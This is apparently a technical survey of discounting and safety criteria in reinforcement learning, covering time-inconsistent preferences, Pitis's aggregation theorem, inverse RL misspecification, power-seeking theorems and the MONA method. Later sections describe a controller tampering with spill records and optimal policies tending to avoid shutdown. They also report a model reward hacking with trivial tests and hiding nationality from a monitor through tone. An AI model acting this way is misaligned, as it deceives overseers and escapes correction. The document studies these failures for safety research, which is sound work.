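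The experiments used a wheeled robot keeping to a lane and a drone flying a vertical loop under a ceiling. The path that each was told to follow deliberately went out of bounds, so following it closely conflicted with safety. Ten training runs were tested on 1,000 episodes each:

| Method | Robot: safe episodes | Robot: sideways error | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
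| Safe-arrival backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |

A separate layer, rather than the safe-arrival value, made the episodes safe. It corrects every proposed action so that the backup policy can still rescue the system, and without it the drone was safe in none of its episodes. The layer relies on a known model of the dynamics, which CPO and SAC-Lagrangian (a method that uses a Lagrange multiplier) don't require. The safe-arrival value made the system less conservative. In the drone task, it allowed the backup to recover from 84 per cent of relevant states, compared with 60 per cent for a hand-designed backup.

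### Counting violations without discounting

For a task that is certain to end, a designer can use γ = 1 for harm while still discounting the reward. The system then keeps two estimates for each action: the expected discounted reward, and the expected number of violations from now until the end. The violation estimate satisfies

Q_V(s, a) = v(s, a) + E[ min over a′ of Q_V(s′, a′) ]

where v is 1 if the step breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. The system picks the action with the lowest Q_V and uses reward only to break ties. A violation 500 steps away then counts as much as one at the next step, and no reward can compensate for it. The designer can still lower the γ for reward to make learning more stable without making late violations cheaper.

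Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, works on systems that put compliance with norms ahead of reward. When such a system learns its estimates of violations and reward from data, exact ties in estimated violations are rare. Under a strict ranking, a difference of 0.001 in estimated violations, which may be noise, then overrides any difference in reward. Treating small differences as ties fixes this, but the system can then accept a small real risk at every step.

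The count is also useful only if violations are defined well. Alcaraz describes a version of Pac-Man in which the player must not eat ghosts, except in self-defence when next to an orange one. Eating ghosts earns extra reward, so a policy that seeks out orange ghosts to eat them gets a high reward with no violations, though it defeats the purpose of the rule. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance* and proposes checking whether the system itself caused the exception to apply, and whether it could have reached its goal while following the rule.

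If a task never ends, every policy may lead to infinitely many violations, in which case the designer has to return to using averages.

### Rare catastrophes

A one-in-a-thousand chance of spilling a million litres has the same expected cost as a certain spill of 1,000. No criterion based on the expected total separates them, whatever the discount factor. A *risk-sensitive* criterion does so by replacing the expected total with

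(1/θ) ln E[ exp(θS) ]

where S is the total cost and θ > 0 sets how much extra weight large totals receive. With θ = 0.00001, the certain spill still scores 1,000, but the gamble scores about 314,000.

Discounting weakens this protection in two ways. Multiplying a late cost by γ^t makes it smaller, and the formula behaves more like a plain average when costs are smaller. For example, if γ = 0.99 and the gamble takes place at step 229 instead of step 0, its expected discounted cost falls from 1,000 to 100, and its risk-sensitive score falls from 314,000 to about 172.

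For the same reason, the best discounted plan can change over time, with less caution about later steps. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (Pitera and Stettner, 2026) explains that Blackwell's theorem therefore doesn't carry over directly, since its proof needs a finite list of policies that act the same way at every step. A weaker version holds, in which the rule that the discounted plan uses at any given step, if applied forever, is optimal for the risk-sensitive average once γ is close enough to 1, though how close may depend on the step.

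This version assumes that the system keeps mixing among its states, so it again leaves out irreversible damage. The risk-sensitive average also divides by the number of steps, so a gamble that the system takes only once adds nothing to the long-run average, however bad the possible outcome.

### Four cases compared

The table applies the criteria to four policies. The first causes 1,000 units of harm at step 0 and none afterwards, and the second causes the same harm at step 1,000 instead. The third causes one unit at every step forever. The fourth has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a million units at step 0 and otherwise causes none. For the criteria that need an end point, each task lasts 2,000 steps and ends in the safe region unless a failure comes first. Any step with harm counts as both a violation and a failure. Lower numbers are better, except in the bottom row.

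| Criterion | Early one-off harm | Late one-off harm | Permanent low harm | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted cost, γ = 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.04 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Average cost | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blackwell ranking (1 = best) | 2, tied | 1 | 4 | 2, tied |
| Worst possible step | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected violations, γ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.001 |
| Risk-sensitive total, θ = 0.00001 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | about 314,000 |
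| Safe-arrival value, β = 0.999 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.135 |

Permanent low harm ranks worst by average cost and best by worst step. The rare catastrophe ties with the early harm in the Blackwell ranking because the two have the same expected discounted cost at every γ. The rare catastrophe looks almost harmless by expected violations, since the count doesn't depend on severity. Its safe-arrival value is 0.1351, nearly the same as the 0.1352 of a policy with no risk.

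The violation and safe-arrival rows depend heavily on what counts as a violation or a failure. If the designer ignores steps with fewer than 100 units of harm, the permanent harm has no violations and a safe-arrival value of 0.135, although it totals 2,000 units before the task ends.

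## Learning and combining people's time preferences

All the criteria so far let the designer decide how much later harm counts. The designer could instead learn this from the people the system serves, by asking how they trade off sooner and later outcomes or by observing their choices. This is harder than estimating a single discount rate, because people don't seem to discount at a fixed rate, and different people discount differently.

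Behavioural experiments suggest that *hyperbolic discounting* describes people better than exponential discounting does. It gives an outcome t steps ahead the weight

1 / (1 + kt)

where a larger k means more impatience. The weight falls quickly at first and slowly later. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give a familiar consequence. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. With k = 0.2 per day, the distant $110 is worth 15.28 and the distant $100 is worth 14.29, so waiting is better. Thirty days later the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 only 91.67.

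Someone who discounts exponentially never reverses in this way. Each day's weight is γ times the previous day's, so they always compare 100 with 110γ, however far away both payments are. They wait on both occasions if γ is above 0.909 and on neither if it is lower.

### Acting on preferences that will change

If preferences reverse, the best policy is no longer obvious. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym membership. Buying it costs 1, exercising at the next step costs 16, and enjoying the results a step later is worth 30. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than going home, worth 0. Once the person has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

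A *resolute* agent keeps to its first plan and exercises. A *naive* agent replans at every step, assuming it will follow the new plan, so it buys the membership but then goes home. A *sophisticated* agent foresees that it won't exercise and never buys the membership. Under exponential discounting, all three behave the same way.

Lattimore and Hutter give the exact condition for avoiding such conflicts. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent at step k puts on a reward at step t. The agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a number α_k such that

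d(k, t) = α_k d(1, t) for all t ≥ k

The agent may rescale its original weights as it ages but must keep their proportions. Rescaling doesn't change how it ranks plans. If the proportions changed, two rewards could be equal in value under the original weights but not under the later ones.

If the weight depends only on the delay t − k, as it does for most discount functions, the condition requires each weight to be a constant multiple of the one before, which is exponential discounting. An agent that always looks two steps ahead is therefore inconsistent. Weights tied to a fixed date can be consistent without being exponential. For example, an agent is consistent if it counts everything equally until step 1,000 and nothing afterwards.

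An agent that looks only a fixed distance ahead may never collect a reward. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can stop now for a reward of 1/2, at the next step for 2/3, at the one after for 3/4, and so on. If it counts only the current step and the next, it always plans to stop at the next step, and so never stops. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 waits two steps and takes 3/4. Small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors in γ, cause little loss, because the loss is bounded by how much the weights change over time.

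The condition also clarifies the earlier case of an uncertain hazard, where the weight on step t was 1/(1 + t/100). This is hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.01, but it need not cause reversals. If the process survives 100 steps, updating the estimate of its hazard lowers k to 0.005. The new weights are exactly twice the old ones at every later step, so the preferred plan does not change. Reversals arise when t is reset to 0 but k is kept at 0.01.

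### Averages of exponential discounters

Averaging exponential weights over the uncertain hazard produces hyperbolic ones, and *Failure of Smooth Pasting Principle and Nonexistence of Equilibrium Stopping Rules* (2018) treats a broad class of discount functions as averages of exponential ones. The same averaging applies to groups. *A New Class of Problems in the Calculus of Variations* (2015) notes that people with constant but different discount rates may have a collective rate that isn't constant.

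Take two people who discount at 1 and 7 per cent a year, and give them equal weight. The group's weight on year t is the average of e^(−0.01t) and e^(−0.07t). The effective rate is the constant rate that would give the same weight:

| Year | Average weight | Weight at a constant 4% | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.961 | 0.961 | 3.96% |
| 10 | 0.701 | 0.670 | 3.56% |
| 100 | 0.184 | 0.018 | 1.69% |
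| 400 | 0.009 | 0.0000001 | 1.17% |

By year 100, the impatient person's weight is about 0.001 and hardly affects the average, so the group discounts almost as the patient person does.

The group can therefore reverse its choice even when neither member does. Suppose it must choose between a benefit of 100 in year 50 and one of 102.5 in year 51. Today the later benefit has the higher average value, 32.2 against 31.8. In year 50, if the two members again get equal weight, the later benefit is worth 98.5 on average, so the group takes the 100. Throughout, the patient member prefers the later benefit and the impatient member prefers the earlier one.

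The economist Martin Weitzman used this averaging for a single planner who doesn't know the right discount rate. *Declining Discount Rates* (Cropper, Freeman and colleagues, 2014) explains that the expected present value of a benefit depends on the average of the possible discount factors, not on the average rate. Because e^(−rt) is convex in r, the average factor is larger than the factor at the average rate, by Jensen's inequality. *Determining Benefits and Costs for Future Generations* (Arrow, Cropper and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of $1,000 due in 100 years, which has a present value of $18.32 if the rate is 4 per cent, but an expected present value of $184.40 if the rate is equally likely to be 1 or 7 per cent throughout.

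The effective rate falls only if the uncertainty persists. If each year's rate were an independent draw of 1 or 7 per cent, the high and low years would mostly cancel out, and the effective rate would stay at 3.96 per cent. Newell and Pizer, in *Discounting the distant future*, estimated the persistence from two centuries of US interest rates. When they modelled the rate as a random walk, the rate for discounting from one year to the next fell from 4 per cent to 2 per cent after 100 years and 0.5 per cent after 300. That raised the value of a benefit 400 years away more than fortyfold. They also fitted a model in which rates drift back to an average. The size of the effect depends on which model is used, and even two centuries of data may not be enough to choose between them.

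Britain and France both adopted discount rates that decline over time. France's rate was 4 per cent for the first 30 years and 2 per cent after that.

Uncertainty about the discount rate and disagreement about it give the same table but have different consequences. A planner who is unsure of the rate can learn about it, so a revised plan reflects new information. Two people who differ in patience will still differ in year 50, and someone will have to decide whether to weight them equally again.

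### Pitis's theorem

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proves that this difficulty is general. His example is a person who can work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5 on the day, with a discount factor of 0.5. Work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives:

| Plan | From play | From work | Total |
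|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. Tomorrow the calculation is the same, so the person plays again and ends up with the worst plan in the table. The pump controller that resets its clock makes the same mistake, so it never services the pump.

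The theorem concerns several preferences, which may belong to different people or be one person's competing aims, and one combined preference. It has four axioms:

1. Preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for choice under uncertainty. Nobody prefers A to B and also B to A. Someone who doesn't prefer A to B, or B to C, doesn't prefer A to C. Mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other gamble is worse.
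2. Preferences are dynamically consistent, so today's ranking of what to do tomorrow matches tomorrow's ranking.
3. If every individual preference is indifferent between two options, so is the combined one. (Pitis calls this Pareto indifference.)
4. The combination must work for any set of individual preferences, and each of them must be able to affect the result.

Suppose there are at least three policies, none of them a mixture of the other two, and every individual preference satisfies axioms 1 and 2. Then no combined preference satisfies all four axioms.

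The proof combines two older results. Axioms 1 and 2 imply that each value function satisfies a Bellman equation. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, axioms 1 and 3 imply that the combined value is a weighted sum of the individual values, with the same weights w_i in every state. Expanding the sum one step ahead gives person i's future value a coefficient of w_i γ_i. Expanding the combined value directly gives it a coefficient of w_i γ_Σ, where γ_Σ is the combined discount factor. The two coefficients agree for arbitrary preferences only if every γ_i equals γ_Σ, but axiom 4 allows the γ_i to differ.

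The assumption that gives way most easily is that the weights ignore history. Pitis proves that a consistent combination exists if each weight shrinks by its own discount factor at every step:

w_i ← w_i γ_i

After one day the weights on play and work are 0.5 and 0.9. Playing again before working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, and working straight away is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the person works as planned. The reward for playing now depends on how many days have passed, which the original state doesn't record, so the combined reward is *non-Markovian*. A designer can make it Markovian again by adding one number per objective to the state. Similarly, when a constraint rather than a discount function causes the inconsistency, the designer can add the remaining budget to the state.

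### One system, several people

Pitis gives the example of a household robot that serves Alice and her husband Bob. Suppose Alice's discount factor is 0.99 per day and Bob's is 0.95, and the robot starts by weighting them equally. To stay consistent, it has to multiply Alice's relative weight by 0.99/0.95 every day. After 30 days her wishes count 3.4 times as much as Bob's, and after 100 days 62 times as much. These weights apply to every decision, including what to cook that evening, even though Bob is as hungry on day 100 as on day 0.

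The consistent solution thus follows only the preferences both people had on the first day. Pitis calls this a first-period dictatorship and considers it a strong argument against relying on consistency over long horizons. One of the two compromises he suggests is *N-step commitment*, in which the robot resets the weights every N steps, so no plan binds it for longer than that. The procrastinator would then play once every N days.

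*Historical discounting* instead moves the weights slightly back towards their current starting values at every step. A parameter η sets how much of the accumulated history is kept each time. Pitis tests it on a procrastinator whose tastes shift over the first ten steps, from wanting to play now to valuing an occasional day off. At η = 1, the plan is to play once and work forever, which has a value of 3.2 under the first day's preferences. At η = 0.9, the plan is to play once, work for 14 steps and then play every tenth step. This plan still reflects the later tastes, and its value under the first day's preferences is 3.105, only 3 per cent lower.

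A designer can also avoid the theorem by using one discount factor for everyone, because equal factors permit fixed weights. Language-model training does this incidentally when it combines several scores at γ = 1. However, this approach overrides the time preferences of anyone who doesn't share the common factor. Pitis leaves open whether there is an "objective" time preference that could justify a common factor, and whether impatience deserves moral weight at all is a question for ethics.

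The theorem doesn't show how large the loss from fixed weights is in practice. The loss may be negligible when the discount factors are close together and tasks last only a few steps, but it grows the longer the system acts for the same people.

### Inferring costs from behaviour

All this assumes that the designer knows what people value. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer this from their behaviour. It starts from a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how a reward function produces behaviour, and looks for the reward function that would produce the observed behaviour. A common model is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which a person takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)). Q* is the best discounted total reward obtainable after taking that action, and a larger β means fewer mistakes.

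Because Q* contains γ, the learner has to assume a discount factor. Suppose a technician declines a service costing 1 that would prevent a leak ten weeks later. The technician considers the leak 2.5 times as bad as the service but discounts at γ = 0.9 per week, so the leak's discounted cost is only 0.87. A learner that assumes γ = 0.99 underestimates the technician's impatience and wrongly concludes that the technician considers the leak less than 1.11 times as bad as the service.

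Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove how bad such errors can get. Their proof uses *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. When rewards are discounted at γ and summed, these terms cancel except for one that depends on the starting state. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, and Φ can't be inferred from behaviour.

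The terms no longer cancel at another discount factor. Suppose the learned reward for the pump includes shaping at γ = 0.99, with Φ = 10,000 when the pump is leaking and zero otherwise. A controller that uses this reward at γ = 0.98 gets a spurious bonus of (0.99 − 0.98) × 10,000 = 100 each time the pump starts to leak. If the two discount factors are closer together, a larger Φ produces the same bonus.

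To measure the error, Skalse and Abate standardise reward functions before comparing them. For a transition function τ, which gives the probability of each next state, and a discount factor γ, let c(R) be the smallest reward function, by the ordinary Euclidean length ‖·‖₂, that differs from R only by two kinds of change. One is potential shaping with γ. The other is moving reward between possible next states without changing the expected reward of any action. Let s(R) = c(R)/‖c(R)‖₂, or c(R) itself if its length is zero. The distance is then

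d_{τ,γ}(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖₂

This distance is one of the STARC metrics. It runs from 0, when the two functions rank all policies identically, to 1, when their standardised forms are exact opposites. A distance of 0.5 means the standardised forms are 60 degrees apart. The worst-case loss from optimising one function instead of the other is small if and only if the distance is small.

A behavioural model f is *ε-robust* to misspecification with g if a learner that assumes f, when g is the truth, can only infer reward functions within ε of the right one. (The definition also requires that f could explain everything g produces, and that the error stays within ε when f is correct.) The theorem is then:

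Let f_γ be a behavioural model whose output doesn't change under potential shaping with γ. Let γ₁ ≠ γ₂, and let τ be non-trivial, meaning that in some state the choice of action affects what happens next. Then for every γ₃ and every ε < 0.5, f_γ₁ is not ε-robust to misspecification with f_γ₂ under d_{τ,γ₃}.

γ₁ is the assumed discount factor, γ₂ the true one and γ₃ the one used to measure the error. The result holds however close γ₁ and γ₂ are. The figure of 0.5 comes from the shaping argument. Because γ₃ differs from at least one of γ₁ and γ₂, two reward functions that explain the same behaviour can be a distance of 1 apart, so any guess is at least 0.5 from one of them. Boltzmann-rational and optimal behaviour both meet the condition on f_γ.

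A learned reward can become unreliable if the designer later changes γ, even if the learner used the right γ. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward inferred from Boltzmann-rational behaviour ranks every policy correctly as long as the environment and γ stay the same. If the reward is used at a different γ, the same data are consistent with reward functions a distance of 1 apart. A designer therefore can't safely learn costs from impatient people and then raise γ to make the system more far-sighted.

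These are worst-case results that count every reward function that fits, including ones with very large shaping terms, which a learner that favours simple explanations would probably not choose. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a more accurate behavioural model reduced the error. The theorem shows only that a nearly correct γ does not guarantee a nearly correct reward.

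The form of discounting also matters. In their 2025 paper, Skalse and Abate study Boltzmann versions of the resolute, naive and sophisticated agents, in tasks that always end. Let d₁(t) be the observed agent's weight on step t. In nearly every environment, unless d₁(1)/d₁(0) equals γ, every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour in that agent but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting at γ. For a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2, the ratio is 0.833, so the result applies to every exponential factor except 0.833. Even at 0.833, the same problem arises in some environments, because the hyperbolic and exponential discount functions differ at later steps.

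Neither more data nor assuming the right form would help, because the behaviour is the same in both cases. The paper doesn't establish how large the error is when a learner wrongly assumes exponential discounting.

### Judges who score prospects

Many systems learn from people's comparisons instead of their actions, but this doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Someone who compares two short clips of behaviour may judge where each is heading as well as what happens in it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows what can go wrong if the learner treats such judgements as being about the clip alone.

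The example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, a means state with a reward of −1 and an end state with a large reward M. An agent that tries to leave the common state reaches the means with a small probability ε per step. From there it can stay or move on to the end, which returns it to the common state. The person wants the highest average reward, so the agent should keep cycling through the three states. Staying at the means forever earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

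With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, a round takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or 0.19 per step. If the learned reward is correct except that it gives the means +1 instead of −1, staying there appears to earn 1 per step and going round only 0.21. The optimal policy for the learned reward is then the worst one for the person.

Marklund and colleagues define the mixture precisely. Let r be the true reward and V* the value of each state, meaning how much more than the long-run average an optimal policy will collect from there on. A learned reward mixes the two to degree β if, apart from shifting and rescaling, it equals

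(1 − β) r + β V*

They prove that any fixed β above zero leads to the worst policy once M is large enough and ε is small enough. In the example above, a β of about 0.06 is enough. With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, a β of only 0.002 is enough.

Adding V* to the reward is harmful because the agent receives it again at every step. Potential shaping avoids this harm by subtracting a state's bonus when the agent leaves that state and adding nothing while the agent stays there.

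Ordinary reward learning can produce the mixture. Suppose judges score a clip by the rewards in it plus V* of its last state, while the learner assumes they count only the rewards. If the judges compare pairs of single transitions that share a starting state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals V* plus a constant. In the example, this learned reward gives the worst policy whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is only slightly above 1 when ε is small. Longer clips lead to a mixture of r and V* instead.

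The theorems about the worst policy cover only this three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures when the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some unrewarding but promising state is easy to stay in. A cleaning robot might meet these conditions if raters liked seeing it fetch its equipment. Marklund and colleagues also concede that real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V*.

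A cost model's score for bad medical advice is also a forecast of harm. This causes few problems when the system scores a response once, but if it adds up such scores over many steps, it counts the same expected harm repeatedly.

### Helping people who discount hyperbolically

An inaccurate model of someone's discounting can still be good enough for a narrower purpose. In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) consider an app that encourages people to do their physical therapy. The person has a goal worth 1, closer distractions worth less, and a small burden at every step. At each step, the app can do nothing or make the person temporarily more far-sighted, for instance by reminding them of a favourite sport. The person discounts hyperbolically, but planning is much easier if the app assumes exponential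 discounting.

Missing a necessary intervention is worse than sending an unnecessary one, so Moore and colleagues look for a discount factor that never underestimates the pull of a distraction. They prove that the usual conversion, γ = e^(−k), misses no necessary intervention if the app also assumes that its interventions work as well as possible. But it overstates people's impatience. With k = 0.2, a goal ten steps away has a hyperbolic weight of 0.33 but an exponential weight of 0.14. Jensen's inequality again explains the gap, because the conversion discounts at the average hazard, whereas the hyperbolic function averages exponential discounts over the possible hazards.

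Moore and colleagues therefore derive a higher factor, γ_safe, which also misses no necessary interventions but causes fewer unnecessary ones. Calculating it requires only the person's k, not knowledge of the environment, and existing questionnaires can estimate k. The experiments relax the proofs' simplifying assumptions about randomness, rewards along the way and errors in the person's choices.

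The exponential model did better than the hyperbolic one when the app had to learn how the person's situation changes from step to step, even if the app knew the person's exact k. The hyperbolic model predicted the values of the person's options more accurately, but it led the app to miss more interventions. Fixing γ at γ_safe also worked better than learning γ along the way, especially in early episodes, when there was little data.

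The study used simulated people and small problems, so it is weak evidence about real patients. The app's task was also easier than inverse reinforcement learning, because the goal was already known and the app only had to predict whether the person would give up before reaching it.

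## Short horizons as a safety measure

A low discount factor gives little weight to late harm, but it also gives little weight to late gains, which many of the plans that worry safety researchers depend on. Acquiring money, computing power or control over a monitoring system usually requires a sacrifice first and brings benefits later. A system that discounts steeply has less reason to make that sacrifice.

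Suppose the pump controller could spend 20 weeks working its way into the software that records spills, at a cost equivalent to 0.1 litres a week. After that, it could make the record show half a litre less every week forever. Tampering lowers the discounted total if

0.5γ^20 > 0.1(1 − γ^20)

which requires a γ above 0.914. An optimal controller therefore leaves the record alone at γ = 0.9 and tampers with it at γ = 0.99. A larger prize can still outweigh the discount. At γ = 0.9, tampering becomes worthwhile once it hides 0.73 litres a week.

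Short-term work is also easier to grade. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman point out that people can judge software or a bridge design on its own merits, but can't judge a company's strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out. They expect most of AI's power to come from systems with only short-term goals. They also expect people assisted by such systems to be able to compete with an AI that plans over years, because the world is too chaotic for very elaborate plans to be worthwhile.

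Part of their evidence comes from Swedish army test scores. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors had scored 1.2 above, though the executives earned three times as much. This is weak support because companies also choose leaders for other qualities, which lowers executives' average score even if intelligence helps, and because scores within the human range can't show what a far more capable planner could do.

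### Power as average attainable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask how common the incentive to gain power is across possible goals. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by averaging over many reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E[ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here V*_R(s, γ) is the highest discounted total reward obtainable from state s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the system can't influence the reward for its current state. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1. One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with higher POWER.

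For example, a robot at a fork can go left, which switches it off for good, or right, into a hall where it can stay forever or move on to one of eight rooms and stay there forever. Each state has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For any γ, the off state has a POWER of 0.5, the average of one draw, and the hall has a POWER of 0.9, the average of the best of nine draws.

The robot's best choice at the fork does depend on γ. Let x be the reward for being off, y the reward for the hall, and M the best reward among the hall and the eight rooms. Going right is better when

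(1 − γ)y + γM > x

Because x is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below any number in that range equals the number itself. The chance that going right is optimal is therefore the average of the left-hand side, 0.5(1 − γ) + 0.9γ, or 0.5 + 0.4γ. If a corridor delays the robot, so that it chooses its resting place k steps after the fork, the chance becomes 0.5 + 0.4γ^k:

| γ | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
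|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 64% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 86% | 65% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 90% | 86% |

Near γ = 1, avoiding the off state is optimal for about nine in ten reward functions. At γ = 0, only the next state's reward counts, and either choice is equally likely to lead to the higher one. A completely short-sighted robot is therefore indifferent to power, not averse to it. If the designer rewarded entering the hall, the robot would go there at any γ.

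### What the theorems prove

The percentages depend on the rewards being drawn uniformly at random. Turner and colleagues avoid choosing a distribution by taking any reward function and rearranging its rewards among the states in every possible way. An action "tends to" be optimal if it is better than the alternative in at least as many rearrangements as it is worse. Suppose the robot's ten possible resting places, including the off state, all have different rewards. The off state has the highest reward in a tenth of the rearrangements, so when γ is close enough to 1, the robot should avoid it in the other nine tenths.

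One result from Turner and colleagues holds for every γ from 0 to 1. If the options that follow one action include a relabelled copy of the options that follow another, the action with more options tends to be optimal and to lead to more power, given some conditions on which states the system can reach. The fork without a corridor meets this requirement, since staying in the hall is a copy of staying off, so a low γ can weaken the tendency towards power there but can't reverse it. Adding the corridor breaks the match because the robot must pass through extra states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the exact symmetry is hard to satisfy.

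Their main theorem needs less symmetry but applies only to policies that maximise long-run average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1. For these policies, only the states or cycles where the system can end up matter, and the policies tend towards larger sets of them. A system that has been shut down can't reach any other states, so average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for instance, dying leads to a single final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them don't resemble the game's score.

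POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that strictly gains power at γ = 1 also does so at values close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave open whether the corresponding result about optimal actions extends to γ slightly below 1. An action that gains more power is not always more likely to be optimal. In one of their examples, with uniform rewards and γ = 1, an action leads to a POWER of 3/4 instead of 2/3 but is optimal for only a third of the reward functions.

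These results concern optimal policies in finite problems where the system observes the full state. Trained systems are rarely optimal, and they may not know about the options that give a state its POWER. For example, a person has the power to win the lottery by this definition, because some policy picks the winning ticket, even if the person doesn't know which ticket that is. Designers also don't choose reward functions by shuffling rewards at random. The theorems show which behaviour would score well under a wide range of objectives if training came close to the optimum. Turner and colleagues say explicitly that the theorems don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

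### How MONA works

A short horizon alone produces policies that perform poorly. At γ = 0 the pump controller never services the pump, because the leak caused by skipping service comes a week later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, keeps the short horizon and has an overseer supply the foresight. The method targets multi-step *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designer wouldn't want and needs at least two steps together to do it.

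Training with MONA works as follows:

1. The system attempts a task, and the trainer records each step.
2. An overseer scores each action by how useful it looks for the rest of the task, without using what the action actually led to.
3. The trainer cuts the record into single steps and credits each action with its own immediate reward plus its approval score.
4. An ordinary policy update makes actions with a high sum more likely.

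In each state, the ideal policy therefore picks the action that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A the approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning would also credit the action with all the later rewards.

In the pump example, suppose the overseer knows the costs that follow each action and discounts them at γ = 0.9. Servicing a due pump gets an immediate reward of −1 and an approval of −4.26, for a sum of −5.26. Leaving it running gets a reward of 0 and an approval of −6.06, for a sum of −6.06. The controller therefore services the pump, although it optimises only one step. If the overseer doesn't know about the leak and gives both actions the same approval, the controller leaves the pump running.

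Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about the policy's performance. If the approval equals the best obtainable future total, MONA finds an optimal policy, because each choice is then the Bellman choice, but the overseer would already have to know the value of every next state. If the approval equals the future total that an expert would earn, the trained policy does at least as well as the expert from every state.

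The MONA paper also uses a causal diagram to compare incentives. A system has a control incentive over a variable if it can influence its objective through that variable. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action can influence the objective through every later state and reward, but under MONA it can do so only through its immediate result, the immediate reward and the approval. The system therefore has no incentive to prepare a hack that increases reward later, but it does have an incentive to make the current action look better to the overseer than it is.

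### Tests against ordinary reinforcement learning

Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods in three environments built to provoke multi-step hacks. In the two environments that used language models, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

The model in both was Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the programming environment, it first wrote ten tests for a coding problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. Gemini was prompted to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at the problems to improve. After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, it had learned to cheat. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each with a list already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. Training with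 MONA led to lower measured reward, but the resulting code did better on separate high-quality tests. Ten training runs of each method showed this pattern.

In the loan environment, the system summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based on the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With a reward of 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, the best possible average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

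MONA reached roughly that score, and ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it. Both had monitor penalties below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary system's score fell sharply and MONA's barely moved. The ordinary system had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor probably didn't cause the concealment, because the system still used tone in an experiment where the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign and rewarded mentions of nationality.

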